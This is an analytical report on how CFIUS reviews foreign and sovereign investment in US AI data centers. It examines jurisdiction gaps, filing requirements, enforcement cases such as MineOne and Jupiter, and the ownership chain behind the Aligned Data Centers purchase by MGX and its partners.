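Suppose the sovereign fund in Ohio takes its direct 5 percent stake, with a veto over the choice of operator, after the data center has opened. For CFIUS to review the investment, the project company must be a US business, which CFIUS rules define as any entity engaged in interstate commerce in the United States. The company almost certainly qualifies because it has a building, a paying tenant and an operating contract.

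An asset on its own may not count as a US business. In one example in the rules, a foreign company that buys an empty warehouse has not acquired a US business, but it has if the staff, customer list and equipment come with the building. The buyer of a vacant data center shell could rely on the empty warehouse example, but the buyer of a working data center could not. A sovereign fund's new Delaware company that ordered $500 million of chips from the manufacturer would probably also escape review, because it would be buying equipment, not a business.

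CFIUS can review any deal that could give a foreign investor control of a US business, whatever the industry. Even if the fund gave up its veto, which may amount to control, CFIUS could still review the deal if the fund got one of three other rights:

- access to important technical information that is not public
- a board seat, an observer's seat or the right to nominate someone to the board
- a part in decisions about the sensitive side of the business

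These lesser rights bring an investment under CFIUS jurisdiction only if the target is a "TID US business" (technology, infrastructure and data). AI data centers meet that definition less often than one might expect given their importance.

A business qualifies through technology if it "produces, designs, tests, manufactures, fabricates, or develops" a critical technology. The most advanced AI chips are critical technology because they are export-controlled, but a data center normally only uses chips that other companies designed and made. For infrastructure, CFIUS uses a fixed list that includes data centers on the same site as an undersea cable's landing station, but not data centers in general. A campus with its own power plant may qualify under the list's entry for the bulk power system if the plant feeds the grid.

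The data category mainly covers businesses that hold certain kinds of personal data, such as health or financial records, on more than a million people. A cloud company may well qualify, but a building owner who never sees the tenants' files probably does not. Encrypted data does not count if the business cannot decrypt it.

Filing is mandatory only when a deal with a TID business involves critical technology for which the investor would need an export license, or gives a foreign state a "substantial interest" in the business through the investor. The parties must then file at least 30 days before closing. The fine for not filing can reach $5 million or the value of the deal, whichever is greater.

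A foreign state could therefore buy control of a very large AI data center without having to notify CFIUS, if the business fell outside all three categories. CFIUS could still review the purchase, and lawyers would probably advise the buyer to file anyway. Kirkland & Ellis' *CFIUS at 50* (2026) predicts that CFIUS will treat foreign investment in data center capacity as "presumptively sensitive". CFIUS gives no advisory opinions, according to Paul, Weiss' *CFIUS Releases 2025 Annual Report Alongside Launch of Modernized Portal*, so the parties cannot ask it in advance whether they have to file.

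### Land near military sites

A separate set of rules, Part 802, lets CFIUS review a land deal even if there is no business on the land. Wiley's *CFIUS 2024 Annual Report* describes these rules as covering purchases, leases and concessions near sensitive sites. They apply only if the foreign party gains at least three of four rights: to enter the property, to keep others out, to develop it and to attach fixed structures to it. The covered area extends one mile from many listed military sites and 100 miles from others.

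The 100-mile list has included Dyess Air Force Base, just outside Abilene, Texas, since 2023. CFIUS could therefore review a foreign company's purchase of land beside the Stargate campus, unless an exception applied, such as the one for most land in urban areas. Filing is voluntary for real estate deals, and CFIUS received only seven real estate notices and seven real estate declarations (a shorter type of filing) in 2025.

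### Leases and loans

CFIUS treats a long-term lease as an investment in a US business if the tenant makes substantially all the business decisions, as an owner would. In one of its examples, a foreign company leases a toll road business for 99 years, but the lease falls outside review because the American owner remains responsible for security, supervises the tenant and can end the contract for breaches. A foreign operator that rented an entire working data center, with its staff and customers, would probably be covered, but a foreign AI developer that rented racks or computing time would not be, because it would only be a customer.

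A foreign loan to a US business is not by itself a covered transaction, even if the lender has a claim on the company's shares. CFIUS accepts filings about a loan only when a default or some other condition creates a significant possibility that the foreign lender will gain control or one of the listed rights. It then considers whether the lender has arranged for Americans to run the business. A loan that comes with a share of the profits or a seat on the board can be a covered transaction from the start, because ordinary lenders don't get those rights.

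There is also an exception for foreclosures by groups of banks if the foreign lenders cannot act without the consent of a majority of the American ones, or if they have no lead role and the contract limits their power over the borrower. The foreign fund that bought 54 percent of the Ohio building loan would not meet the first condition, because it could instruct the lenders' agent on its own. CFIUS could probably review a foreclosure that the fund led. But the fund would have had no reason to file when it bought the debt, so CFIUS might not learn of the purchase until the borrower had defaulted.

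### What the parties must disclose

*Procedures for notices*, CustomsMobile's unofficial copy of the CFIUS rules, includes section 800.502, which lists the contents of a notice. Much of the list concerns the US business, including its government contracts and cybersecurity plan. The table covers the parts about ownership and control, and its last column applies them to the sovereign fund's 5 percent stake in Ohio.

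| Subject | What the parties must provide | In Ohio |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of ownership | Name, address and nationality or place of incorporation of every parent, with charts from before and after the deal that give voting and economic percentages | Any holding companies between the data center and the fund |
| Top of the chain | The ultimate owners of a private ultimate parent, or holders of more than 5% of a listed one | The state behind the fund |
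| Government rights | Any stake that a foreign state holds in the investor or its parents, rights to appoint directors or officers, "golden shares" and other special powers | The decree that lets the state appoint the fund's board |
| People | Résumé, birth details, passport and national identity numbers, and foreign government or military service, for directors, officers and individuals with 5% or more | The fund's directors and senior managers |
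| Agreements | The purchase contract, partnership agreements, side agreements and any arrangement among foreign investors to act together | The contract with the veto, and any side letter |
| Finance | Every financial institution involved, including lenders and advisers | The bank that financed the purchase |
| Plans | Any intention to close US facilities, move them abroad or drop certain government contracts | Any plan to shut the site |

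A notice therefore covers both items missing from FinCEN's form, the percentage owned at each link in the ownership chain and the foreign state at the top. Each party must certify its notice, and CFIUS can reject a notice that proves wrong. In one example in the rules, the parties describe a second foreign investor as passive, but CFIUS learns during the review that the investor can appoint two directors. CFIUS may then reject the notice.

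The list of owners that the parties give CFIUS may omit major shareholders when nobody owns half of the investor. If three foreign companies each own a third, none would normally count as a parent under the 50 percent test. The parties would have to disclose any foreign state's interest and any individual with at least 5 percent, but the rules do not clearly require them to list the three companies unless CFIUS asks.

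The larger limitation is that the duty to file applies only if there is a foreign buyer. The sovereign fund invested its other $100 million in Ohio through a fund with an American general partner. If that partner really ran the fund, and no investor had special rights, there was no foreign buyer and nobody would have filed.

### From filing to decision

Parties usually send CFIUS a draft notice before filing a formal one. In 2025, CFIUS took an average of 5.35 business days to comment on drafts and 3.44 to accept a formal notice. A 45-day review then begins, during which the parties normally have three business days to answer each follow-up question. If CFIUS still has concerns, it opens an investigation of up to 45 more days. It also investigates deals that would give a foreign government control, unless senior officials decide that the deal will not harm national security.

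CFIUS can add 15 days in extraordinary circumstances, and the President has 15 days to decide a case that CFIUS refers to him. The legal maximum for the whole process is 120 days, but parties who need more time can withdraw their notice and refile, which restarts the count. Government shutdowns also suspend the deadlines, and those in late 2025 and early 2026 did so for more than 120 days in total.

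Parties can file a declaration instead of a full notice, and CFIUS must respond within 30 days. It may clear the deal, request a full notice, start its own review or reply that it cannot decide from the declaration alone. A cleared deal gets a "safe harbor", so CFIUS will not normally reopen it unless the parties misled the committee or broke an agreement.

CFIUS can also clear a deal on conditions, through a mitigation agreement. The terms it used in 2025 included limits on who may enter a facility or access its systems, approved lists of vendors, separate computer networks, and government approval before the foreign investor increases its stake or rights. Some companies had to appoint a security officer acceptable to the government, and that officer might have to approve visits by foreign nationals. For data centers, Kirkland & Ellis expects access controls, approved vendors and a requirement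 that US persons operate and administer the systems. Under such an agreement, the Ohio fund might keep its 5 percent of the profits but lose its veto and any right to visit the server halls.

Monitoring agencies can demand reports and inspect the site for years afterwards. At the end of 2025, CFIUS was monitoring 234 agreements and conditions. Its agencies made 40 site visits that year, down from 79 in 2024. Kirkland & Ellis attributes the drop mainly to the shutdowns, although the administration has said it wants fewer open-ended agreements.

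By law, CFIUS must keep the parties' information confidential, including the fact that they filed, with a few exceptions. One exception lets the Treasury Secretary, as chair, authorize sharing with other US agencies or allied governments for national security purposes. A registry agency might obtain ownership charts this way, but it could not count on receiving them and could not publish them. The President's decisions, by contrast, must be public.

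### The figures for 2025

CFIUS reviewed or assessed 347 covered transactions in 2025, comprising 207 notices and 140 declarations. It opened investigations into 114 of the notices and cleared 15 notices after the parties signed mitigation agreements. Counting abandoned deals and temporary measures, it imposed or agreed to protective measures for 25 notices. Parties withdrew 61 notices and refiled 51 of them. They abandoned ten deals, seven over national security and three for commercial reasons.

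The total of 347 counts some deals more than once. A deal appears twice if it begins as a declaration and CFIUS then requests a notice, or if the parties withdraw and refile a notice. The National Law Review subtracts 36 requested notices and 37 notices refiled within the year, which leaves about 274 distinct deals.

Lawyers disagree about whether CFIUS is using mitigation less. The National Law Review reports a continuing decline, from 9.6 percent of notices in 2024 to about 7 percent in 2025, but only the 2025 figure includes repeat filings. Kirkland & Ellis put the 2025 share at 9 percent without repeats. The share was 21 percent in 2023, so most of the decline had happened by 2024.

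CFIUS does not count data centers separately. The closest category in its industry tables is "Computing Infrastructure Providers, Data Processing, Web Hosting, and Related Services", which had six notices and two declarations in 2025. Those eight filings could include a web-hosting company with no data center of its own. They could also omit many data centers. A company that rents out buildings might appear under "Lessors of Real Estate", which had three notices, and CFIUS leaves land deals out of the industry tables. The tables also do not show whether anyone filed the $40 billion purchase of Aligned Data Centers, whose buyers include MGX of Abu Dhabi. Congress therefore has no public figure for how many AI data centers CFIUS has reviewed or how much computing power they contain.

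### The Known Investor pilot

Treasury is also testing a way to collect information about investors before they have a deal to file. It started the Known Investor pilot in May 2025 with foreign investors from several countries who were among the most frequent filers. They voluntarily completed a confidential questionnaire that Treasury describes as more extensive than the current filing requirements. In February 2026, Treasury requested public comments on a permanent program.

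An investor would apply to become a "Known Investor Entity" by describing its structure and investments, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Gibson Dunn Discusses CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026). The law firm Pillsbury explains that most of the questions are about how close the investor's ties to adversary countries are. Squire Patton Boggs' *Public Comments Closing Soon on Known Investor Program* (2026) adds that investors would describe their financial performance, investment strategy, portfolio companies and risk management.

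Approved investors would still have to go through CFIUS for each deal, with no guarantee of clearance. Cleary Trade Watch does not expect the legal deadlines to change either (*Treasury Seeks Public Input on CFIUS Known Investor Program*, 2026). The program would save time because CFIUS would no longer have to repeat some questions. In August 2026, Treasury was still reviewing the comments.

The questionnaire is the part of CFIUS's work most like a register, because it covers the investor rather than a particular purchase. A data center register could work the same way. A sovereign fund with stakes in ten campuses would file its ownership details once, and each campus would refer to that entry. But the program relies on volunteers who already file often, so an investor that avoids CFIUS would have no reason to join.

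### Two deals that nobody filed

CFIUS depends on its own staff to find deals that the parties haven't filed. The staff search commercial databases, news reports and intelligence, and take referrals and tips. In 2025, CFIUS identified thousands of possible cases, investigated 90, opened official inquiries into 62 and requested a filing in nine. In two more cases, the parties filed after CFIUS contacted them. A low number of requests may mean that most unfiled deals are harmless, but the count excludes deals that the staff never found.

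MineOne, a British Virgin Islands company with majority Chinese ownership, bought land in Cheyenne, Wyoming, in June 2022. The site was within a mile of Francis E. Warren Air Force Base, which operates nuclear missiles. MineOne and its affiliates prepared it for cryptocurrency mining, which fills buildings with specialized computers and uses a lot of power. They notified CFIUS only after its staff had investigated the purchase in response to a tip from the public. On May 13, 2024, President Biden ordered MineOne to sell the land within 120 days and remove its equipment. He cited the site's proximity to the base and the presence of foreign-made equipment that could help with spying.

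CFIUS's powers were sufficient in this case, but the government learned of the site from a member of the public. The site had been Chinese-owned for almost two years by the time of the order. A registry might have revealed it sooner, depending on where Congress set the threshold. A registry of AI chips would not have covered the site, because machines built for mining cryptocurrency cannot train AI models. A registry of all large computing sites by power demand could have included it.

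The Jupiter Systems case took much longer. Suirui Group, a Chinese company, bought Jupiter in 2020, and neither company notified CFIUS. Jupiter makes video equipment that the US government uses, including in military and critical infrastructure systems. The government first identified the purchase for review in March 2024, according to National Law Review's *Unsheathing its Sword* (2026). In July 2025, President Trump ordered Suirui to sell Jupiter, but Suirui still owned it after at least two extensions of the deadline.

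On February 9, 2026, the Justice Department sued to enforce the order, the first such suit under CFIUS's authority in a federal district court. It asked the court to transfer Jupiter's assets to an independent trustee until a sale. Kirkland & Ellis reports that the court has since rejected Suirui's due process claims and granted a preliminary injunction to move the sale forward.

A register of computing clusters would not have included a maker of video equipment, but the case is relevant here because of the delay. The government identified the deal after about four years and went to court after nearly six. The xAI chip leases run for five years. If the government took as long to find the foreign owner of an AI cluster, a similar lease could end, and the chips could be on their way to another buyer, before a court heard the case.

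### Why new construction can escape review

CFIUS's rules include an example of a greenfield investment, in which a foreign company builds a plant in the United States from scratch. The company arranges the financing, hires the staff and buys the supplies and technology separately. CFIUS cannot review the project as a business investment because the company has not acquired an existing US business. A foreign company could build and own an AI data center in the same way, and CFIUS could review only the land, and only if it was near a listed site.

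The land rules have failed to fill this gap before. In 2022, Treasury concluded that CFIUS had no jurisdiction over a Chinese company's purchase of land for a corn mill near an Air Force base in North Dakota. The base was not then on the Part 802 list. Treasury added it the following year, but farmland and industrial parks away from listed sites remained uncovered.

The exclusion makes more sense for a corn mill than for a data center. A foreign company that builds a mill gives the country a new factory without taking over an American company's secrets, customers or staff. But a foreign-owned data center can come to hold an American company's secrets after construction, when the company moves in as a tenant, installs its chips and loads its models. The lease does not transfer ownership of the building, so CFIUS does not get a new chance to review the foreign landlord.

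Timing can also decide whether a joint venture is covered. If a foreign fund and the Ohio developer had started with bare land, there might have been no US business to acquire. If the developer contributed a project that already had a tenant, a power contract and staff, it would probably be contributing a business, and the parties would then have to prepare the notice as if the foreign partner had bought it. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about a project with permits but no lease. An investor that wanted to avoid review would have reason to join early.

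In his America First Investment Policy of February 2025, President Trump promised to strengthen CFIUS's authority over greenfield investments, in consultation with Congress, to limit foreign adversaries' access to sensitive technologies such as AI. No known law or rule has done this yet. The Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026), updated on August 28, mentions bills on farmland and on investment from China and other adversaries. It also reports continuing concern that Chinese investments in new operations may fall outside CFIUS's current authority.

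### What a standing register would add

Suppose a foreign company builds a data center in Ohio in 2027, far from any military site. In 2028 it signs an American AI developer as a tenant. In 2029 a foreign fund buys most of the construction loan. In 2030 a sovereign wealth fund buys a 5 percent stake with a veto and files a notice with CFIUS. In 2031 the owner replaces the American operator with a foreign contractor, and in 2032 the sovereign wealth fund's government puts a different ministry in charge of the fund.

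CFIUS would probably receive its first filing in 2030, and the notice would describe the site's owners in that year in detail. The parties must report material changes only while the case is open. Unless CFIUS had imposed conditions, nobody would have to update the file in 2031 or 2032. A register with a duty to report changes could record the site's owners over the whole period, including the three years before the notice.

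The register could also include the American-owned sites that CFIUS has no reason to examine. Officials need those entries to add up one owner's computing power and to notice when a foreign buyer replaces an American one. CFIUS's staff could compare the register with their own files and look first at foreign-owned sites with no filing. Such a comparison might have led CFIUS to MineOne without the tip. The comparison would help only if the owner had declared the site truthfully or officials could find it another way, such as through utility records.

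A beneficial ownership register would show that a sovereign fund had a veto, but it would not replace CFIUS review. Officials would still need the contract, the intelligence agencies' assessment and the power to impose conditions before they could act. CFIUS has all three once it knows about a deal that it can review.

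## Gulf and other sovereign investors in AI campuses

CFIUS keeps its files confidential, so outsiders who want to know how much of an American data center a foreign state owns must rely mostly on what the buyers announce. For example, Aligned Data Centers (2026) announced on July 21, 2026, that a consortium had bought all of its equity in a deal that valued the business at about $40 billion. State money from Abu Dhabi, Kuwait and Singapore is invested in the company's chain of owners, but the buyers did not announce the amounts.

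Aligned, based in Dallas, builds and runs data centers for large cloud companies and other customers. Its 51 campuses include sites in Northern Virginia, Ohio, Phoenix, Brazil, Mexico and Chile. The company advertises more than 6.4 gigawatts of capacity, including planned capacity. When the parties announced the deal in October 2025, Telecom Ramblings' *Aligned Data Centers Bought by AIP, MGX, GIP* put the total at 5 gigawatts. Bloomberg's *BlackRock, MGX Make $40 Billion Bet on AI Boom* cited an estimate by the research firm DC Byte that just over 600 megawatts were in service and another 700 were under construction. On those figures, about three quarters of the 5 gigawatts was neither in service nor under construction.

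### The buyers of Aligned

The consortium consists of the AI Infrastructure Partnership (AIP), MGX of Abu Dhabi, and BlackRock's Global Infrastructure Partners (GIP). Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Represents AI Infrastructure Partnership (AIP), MGX, and BlackRock’s Global Infrastructure Partners* (2025) lists MGX and GIP as founders of AIP, along with BlackRock, Microsoft and Nvidia. MGX may therefore hold stakes in Aligned both directly and through AIP.

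Suppose AIP holds 40 percent of Aligned, and MGX holds 25 percent of AIP and 20 percent of Aligned directly. MGX's total share of Aligned would be 0.25 × 0.40 + 0.20, or 30 percent. An official who saw only the direct stake would miss a third of MGX's total share. These percentages are invented because the buyers have not announced the real ones.

News outlets disagree about who leads the consortium that bought Aligned Data Centers. Bloomberg names GIP, Telecom Ramblings names AIP, and Middle East AI News' *MGX-led consortium completes $40 billion Aligned buyout* names MGX. Telecom Ramblings counts xAI among AIP's backers, but Kirkland & Ellis, which advised the consortium, does not mention xAI. Skadden's *MGX and Consortium Close Acquisition of Aligned Data Centers* (2026) shows that MGX had its own lawyers for the purchase, so it probably negotiated some terms for itself.

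The Kuwait Investment Authority and Singapore's Temasek are "financial anchor investors" in AIP, according to Kirkland & Ellis. An anchor investor usually commits a large sum early, but the term does not specify voting rights. The Kuwaiti authority is a government body, while Temasek is a company wholly owned by Singapore's finance minister. This difference in legal form can change a state's percentage, as the CFIUS calculation showed.

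Kuwait may have invested in Aligned by a second route. Milbank advised Wren House, the Kuwait Investment Authority's direct infrastructure arm, "in connection with" the purchase (Milbank, 2026). Wren House may have bought its own stake, or it may only have handled Kuwait's investment in AIP. Milbank's team included a national security partner, which suggests someone considered how the government would view the Kuwaiti money.

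The sellers were funds run by the Australian firm Macquarie Asset Management and co-investors whom the announcements do not name, so Aligned was not purely American-owned before the sale. Macquarie first invested in 2018, when Aligned had two facilities and 85 megawatts, according to Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises on Completed US$40 Billion Sale of Aligned Data Centers* (2026). A registry that began in 2026 would have recorded the new owners without showing whether foreign influence had grown or shrunk.

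### What the buyers left out

The table compares what the parties and their lawyers announced with what an official would need to know to judge who controls Aligned.

| Subject | Announced | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | The consortium bought 100 percent | The split among AIP, MGX and GIP, and any direct Kuwaiti stake |
| Money | About $40 billion for the business, plus $5 billion for growth | How much of the $40 billion is debt, and who supplies the $5 billion |
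| Management | Chief executive Andrew Schaap and his team stay | Who can dismiss them |
| Board | Nothing | The number of seats and who fills them |
| Vetoes | Nothing | Who can block a sale, a loan, a budget or a large lease |
| National security | In 2025, that the deal needed regulatory approvals | Whether anyone notified CFIUS, and any conditions it set |

Readers cannot calculate ownership percentages from the $40 billion price because it is an enterprise value, which includes Aligned's debt as well as its shares. If Aligned owed $15 billion, its shares would be worth about $25 billion, and a $5 billion investment would buy 20 percent of them instead of 12.5 percent.

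The timing is weak evidence about CFIUS's role, since the parties had expected to close in the first half of 2026 and missed that target by three weeks. Latham & Watkins, the sellers' law firm, lists its work on US antitrust law and on foreign investment rules outside the United States but does not mention CFIUS. That omission does not show that nobody filed. The public announcements also do not show whether MGX accepted strict limits on its access to Aligned's buildings or none at all.

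Aligned said its new owners would maintain its "operational independence". They could keep that promise under a shareholder agreement that lets Schaap run daily operations but requires MGX's consent for each new campus. CFIUS could treat some consent rights as control, so the agreement would be more useful to a registry than the announcement.

### Who stands behind MGX

Abu Dhabi launched MGX with two founding partners, Mubadala and G42. Mubadala is a sovereign fund owned by the emirate's government, according to AsianInvestor's *Mubadala broadens AI funding as valuations test capital capacity*. G42 is an Abu Dhabi AI company. Accounts of the Aligned purchase do not give either partner's percentage of MGX.

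Rahman (2026), in *BlackRock-MGX consortium commits $5bn for Aligned Data Centres after closing acquisition*, calls MGX a private investment firm, while EnterpriseAM, a business news service, calls it a "state AI investor". Both labels could be defensible if a state fund and a company with private shareholders jointly own MGX. A registry form with a single box for "state-owned" would lead to the same disagreement.

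MGX's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi. He is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates and the president's brother (Dina, 2026, *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders*). WAM (2026), the country's state news agency, reported that he chaired the board's October meeting. Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs Mubadala, and Peng Xiao, who runs G42, also attended.

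A form that covered only ownership percentages would not show that a senior security official leads MGX's board. That official would still lead the board even if the government owned less than half of the company. CFIUS's control test is better suited to such a case.

Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, according to Middle East AI News. Microsoft therefore has a small indirect interest in MGX, and it is also one of AIP's founders. A complete chart of Aligned's owners would show a chain of ownership running from Microsoft in the United States, through Abu Dhabi, and back to a data center landlord in Texas.

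### How MGX's fund lengthens the chain

MGX, which used to look like a conventional state investor, now also manages money for outside investors. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) reports that investors committed $49 billion to MGX's first fund, $4 billion more than the target, and that the fund had already invested in 14 companies. Dina, citing Bloomberg, describes the investors as sovereign funds from the region, pension funds from around the world and large institutions. *Abu Dhabi's AI investment firm MGX raises $49bn for new fund* (Nagraj, 2026) reports that the investors come from the Gulf, North America, Asia and Europe.

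It is unclear whether the fund holds MGX's stake in Aligned. If it does, the pension funds and foreign states that invested in it also indirectly own Aligned's buildings. Suppose the fund owns 20 percent of Aligned, Abu Dhabi's state investors supplied 30 percent of the fund's money, and another Gulf state supplied 10 percent. Abu Dhabi's share of Aligned's profits through the fund would be 6 percent before fees, and the other state's 2 percent. But MGX would vote the whole 20 percent if it runs the fund.

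Outside money therefore reduces Abu Dhabi's financial share but not its control. It also would not change the result of the CFIUS test for a state's "substantial interest" in a fund, which depends on who owns the general partner. An outsider cannot apply the test to MGX without knowing how Mubadala and G42 divide ownership of MGX.

The other sovereign investors could hold several stakes that are each too small to be reported on a form. For example, a Gulf state with 2 percent of Aligned through MGX's fund might also have invested in AIP. An official could add the two stakes together only if both managers disclosed their investors. The ownership may also change soon. WAM reported that MGX's board had discussed selling some holdings to return money to investors early.

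### An investor in landlords and tenants

MGX also owns stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, competing AI developers that rent computing power. Varghese reports that MGX co-led a $30 billion funding round for Anthropic and a $122 billion round for OpenAI, and bought more Anthropic shares when that company went public in November 2026. MGX's unrealized gain on Anthropic was about $20 billion by November 19.

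MGX also holds shares in SpaceX, which owns xAI and leases out computing capacity. Anthropic is one of SpaceX's largest known computing customers, so MGX has a financial interest on both sides of that contract. At its October meeting, MGX's board noted that SpaceX's revenue from leasing computing capacity was growing faster.

An investor in this position could gain from sharing information or steering capacity to a favored developer. If MGX had a seat on Aligned's board, it might learn that one developer planned to double its space and tell a rival in which MGX had a larger stake. None of the accounts of MGX's investments reports anything like this. MGX may also have less reason to favor one developer, since it loses money if any of the three does badly.

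Investors can openly agree to favor one tenant. MGX, the French state investment bank Bpifrance and the AI developer Mistral plan a venture in France with up to 3 gigawatts of computing capacity, and Mistral will get priority access. A list of shareholders would not show that right. An official studying Aligned would want to know whether any tenant has a similar promise and whether Aligned's owners hold shares in that tenant.

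GIP already co-owns CyrusOne, another Dallas data center company, with the investment firm KKR. A registry that totaled capacity by manager would have to decide whether to credit GIP with all of both companies' capacity, its percentage share of each, or only the capacity of sites where it has the deciding vote.

### Purchases, talks and pledges

Gulf investors have announced far more American data center spending than outsiders can trace to particular buildings. The table lists several of the best-known positions by how firm they are, including some outside the United States for comparison.

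| Investor | Behind it | Investment | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGX, in the consortium | Mubadala and G42 | Aligned, about $40 billion | Completed July 2026 |
| Humain, with the developer DataVolt | Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund owns Humain | Campus at Neom, 360 megawatts in its first phase | 100 megawatts under construction |
| AIP, with Australia's IFM Investors | MGX is an investor in AIP | Stack's Asia Pacific data centers, up to $25 billion | Exclusive talks, September 2026 |
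| MGX | Mubadala and G42 | The Singapore company DayOne | Possible deal, June 2026 |
| MGX | Mubadala and G42 | Stargate | Announced January 2025 as an initial equity investor |
| Qatar Investment Authority | The state of Qatar | Data center partnership with Blue Owl, over $3 billion | Announced September 2025 |
| DataVolt | A Saudi developer | $20 billion in the United States | Announced May 2025 |
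| DAMAC | The Dubai developer Hussain Sajwani | At least $20 billion in the United States | Announced January 2025 |

OpenAI named SoftBank, Oracle, MGX and itself as Stargate's four initial equity investors, but did not say how much MGX would invest. As with the Abilene buildings, that role does not by itself make MGX an owner of any site. Qatar's partnership with Blue Owl also does not show that Qatar invested in the Abilene or Hyperion campuses, because Blue Owl manages many funds.

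The possible Asian deals show how quickly an ownership chain can grow. Warner (2026), in *MGX looks for data center assets in the Asia Pacific*, reports that Blue Owl owns Stack, whose Asia Pacific sites are in Australia, Japan and Malaysia. If the sale goes through, AIP's investors, including Kuwait and Singapore, may gain stakes in buildings in three more countries.

DAMAC is Sajwani's private company, though it often appears in lists of Gulf state money, so its ownership is easier to declare than MGX's. The old Corporate Transparency Act form, on which companies had to name individuals, would suit a company that one man owns. But a registry would have nothing to record until DAMAC buys or builds a site. Companies should have to report signed commitments and completed purchases rather than pledges made beside a president, though such pledges are useful to journalists.

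### American companies in Gulf data centers

American companies also rent computing power from Gulf states. In May 2025, G42 announced Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi that OpenAI and Oracle would operate. G42's data center company, Khazna, is building it. That November, Microsoft and G42 announced a separate 200-megawatt expansion through Khazna. In both projects, an American company uses or operates the data center, and a company that Sheikh Tahnoon chairs supplies the building.

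Saudi Arabia is trying to attract similar customers to Humain. The Dutch cloud company Nebius signed a preliminary agreement for up to 50 megawatts at the Neom campus, according to Arab News. EnterpriseAM reports that Humain and DataVolt will develop the site together, and DataVolt will own and operate it. Nebius would install Nvidia computers there for its own customers. Ownership and use of the campus would therefore be separated in the same way as at one in Texas.

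Humain has agreed with Nvidia on up to 84 megawatts of computing equipment in Saudi Arabia, with about 27,000 chips. The plans include 50 megawatts for an American client that Humain has not named. Humain wants 3 gigawatts of data center capacity by 2030, 30 times what is under construction at Neom. It is also seeking an initial $2.5 billion for a domestic data center fund, to depend less on its state shareholder. Like MGX, it could soon have outside investors whose names are not public.

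A US registry limited to domestic sites would miss all of these clusters. The government could still obtain some information because it controls chip exports. In November 2025, the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting conditions.

An American tenant has a weaker position in a data center abroad than in one in the United States. If a foreign landlord in Ohio locked the tenant out, the tenant could immediately go to an American court. In Abu Dhabi or Neom, the state has influence over the landlord, the electricity supply and the law. Gulf governments want to attract technology companies, so they have good reason not to abuse that power, but a tenant with a large model on the machines would find it hard to leave quickly.

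### The argument over sovereign money

Congress was concerned enough about foreign governments as buyers to write special rules for them into CFIUS law. A state may accept a lower return than a private investor normally would in exchange for technology, information or influence. That concern is reasonable for MGX, whose chairman has official duties that could conflict with Aligned's interests. State direction need not be hostile, however. Saudi Arabia openly uses Humain to diversify its economy, and might prefer that the next 500 megawatts of data center capacity go to Neom instead of Ohio.

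Sovereign investors can be passive. Wired reported in July 2025 that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had told staff the company would seek Gulf investment on purely financial terms, arguing that it would be hard to stay at the frontier without that capital. He still opposed putting large training clusters in the Gulf, because control over the AI supply chain could give authoritarian governments military power or leverage over democracies. His distinction between investment and control is sensible, but it depends on the terms. A small shareholding in a developer, with no special rights, is very different from a founding role in a group that buys the landlord.

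Power industry regulators have relied on similar distinctions. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) used to presume that an investor with less than 10 percent of a utility's votes did not control it, according to *FERC Demands Corporate Tell-All from Section 203 and Market-Based Rate Authority Applicants* (Bay, Chum and colleagues, 2024), which contrasts this simple test with two 2024 orders. A registry with the same cutoff would miss the sovereign fund in Ohio, which has a 5 percent stake and a veto.

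Supporters of the Aligned deal can also point to its American managers. BlackRock's GIP has long experience of running infrastructure, and Schaap remains in charge in Dallas. This argument is fairly strong for Temasek, whose known investment in Aligned is through AIP. It is weaker for MGX, which helped found AIP and also bought into Aligned directly, because an American chief executive offers little protection if a foreign shareholder can help dismiss him.

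Ties to China have been the most specific objection. In January 2024, Mike Gallagher, then the Republican chairman of the House committee on competition with China, asked the Commerce Department to consider export restrictions on G42, citing its links to Huawei and other Chinese companies. G42 denied the allegations and said the next month that it had sold its Chinese investments. Microsoft invested in G42 that April, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. These steps address part of Gallagher's case, but outsiders cannot verify every past relationship.

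MGX's interest in DayOne, which began as the international arm of the Chinese data center company GDS, could revive the question of Chinese influence. Depending on the terms, a purchase might bring MGX closer to Chinese shareholders or reduce their influence by buying them out. A form should therefore require disclosure of who else holds shares and what rights they keep.

David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, argued in 2025 that refusing to sell chips to the Gulf would push its governments toward Huawei. He also considered smuggling easy to detect, because server racks are heavy and an inspector can count them. A count can show whether the machines are still there, but finding out whether a Chinese company is using them over the internet would require customer records.

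Trump's America First Investment Policy promised faster reviews for investors from allied and partner countries if they keep their distance from foreign adversaries. This gives Gulf funds a reason to cut Chinese ties and document that they have done so. Treasury's Known Investor pilot already collects that kind of information from investors that volunteer to take part.

The need for capital is real, but the argument is stronger for some companies than for others. AIP wants to invest $30 billion of equity and up to $100 billion including debt. Aligned had raised more than $12 billion of equity and debt commitments in January 2025, before the sale, and still had most of its planned capacity to build. Meta, by contrast, financed Hyperion mainly with bonds sold to American investors. A large company with steady revenue has financing options that a developer with thousands of megawatts still to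 build may lack.

That dependence also gives a passive investor leverage. The consortium promised $5 billion more for Aligned's expansion, but the company will probably need much more than that to build everything it plans. A sovereign fund with no veto could still influence which campus Aligned builds next by agreeing to finance one in Ohio but not one in Phoenix. Ownership percentages would not show this power, and a registry could record it only if companies were asked who has committed money for future construction and on what conditions.

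## Ownership questions already put to landholders, contractors, telecom licensees and chip buyers

Aligned's buyers did not announce who holds which share or veto, but federal agencies already require some companies to disclose such details. The agencies ask ownership questions of foreign investors in farmland, contractors that do classified work, telecom licensees and foreign buyers of advanced chips. A data center company can belong to any of these groups, though none of the agencies' rules was written for AI data centers.

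The Agricultural Foreign Investment Disclosure Act of 1978 (AFIDA) gives foreign investors 90 days to tell the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) when they acquire or transfer an interest in agricultural land, including any land farmed within the past five years. The law can apply to data center projects because developers frequently buy or lease rural land that they expect to have rezoned, according to National Law Review's *Proposed USDA Rules Could Expand Reporting Requirements for Data Center Projects* (2026). *USDA Reopens AFIDA Comment Period* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, lists data center companies among the late filers.

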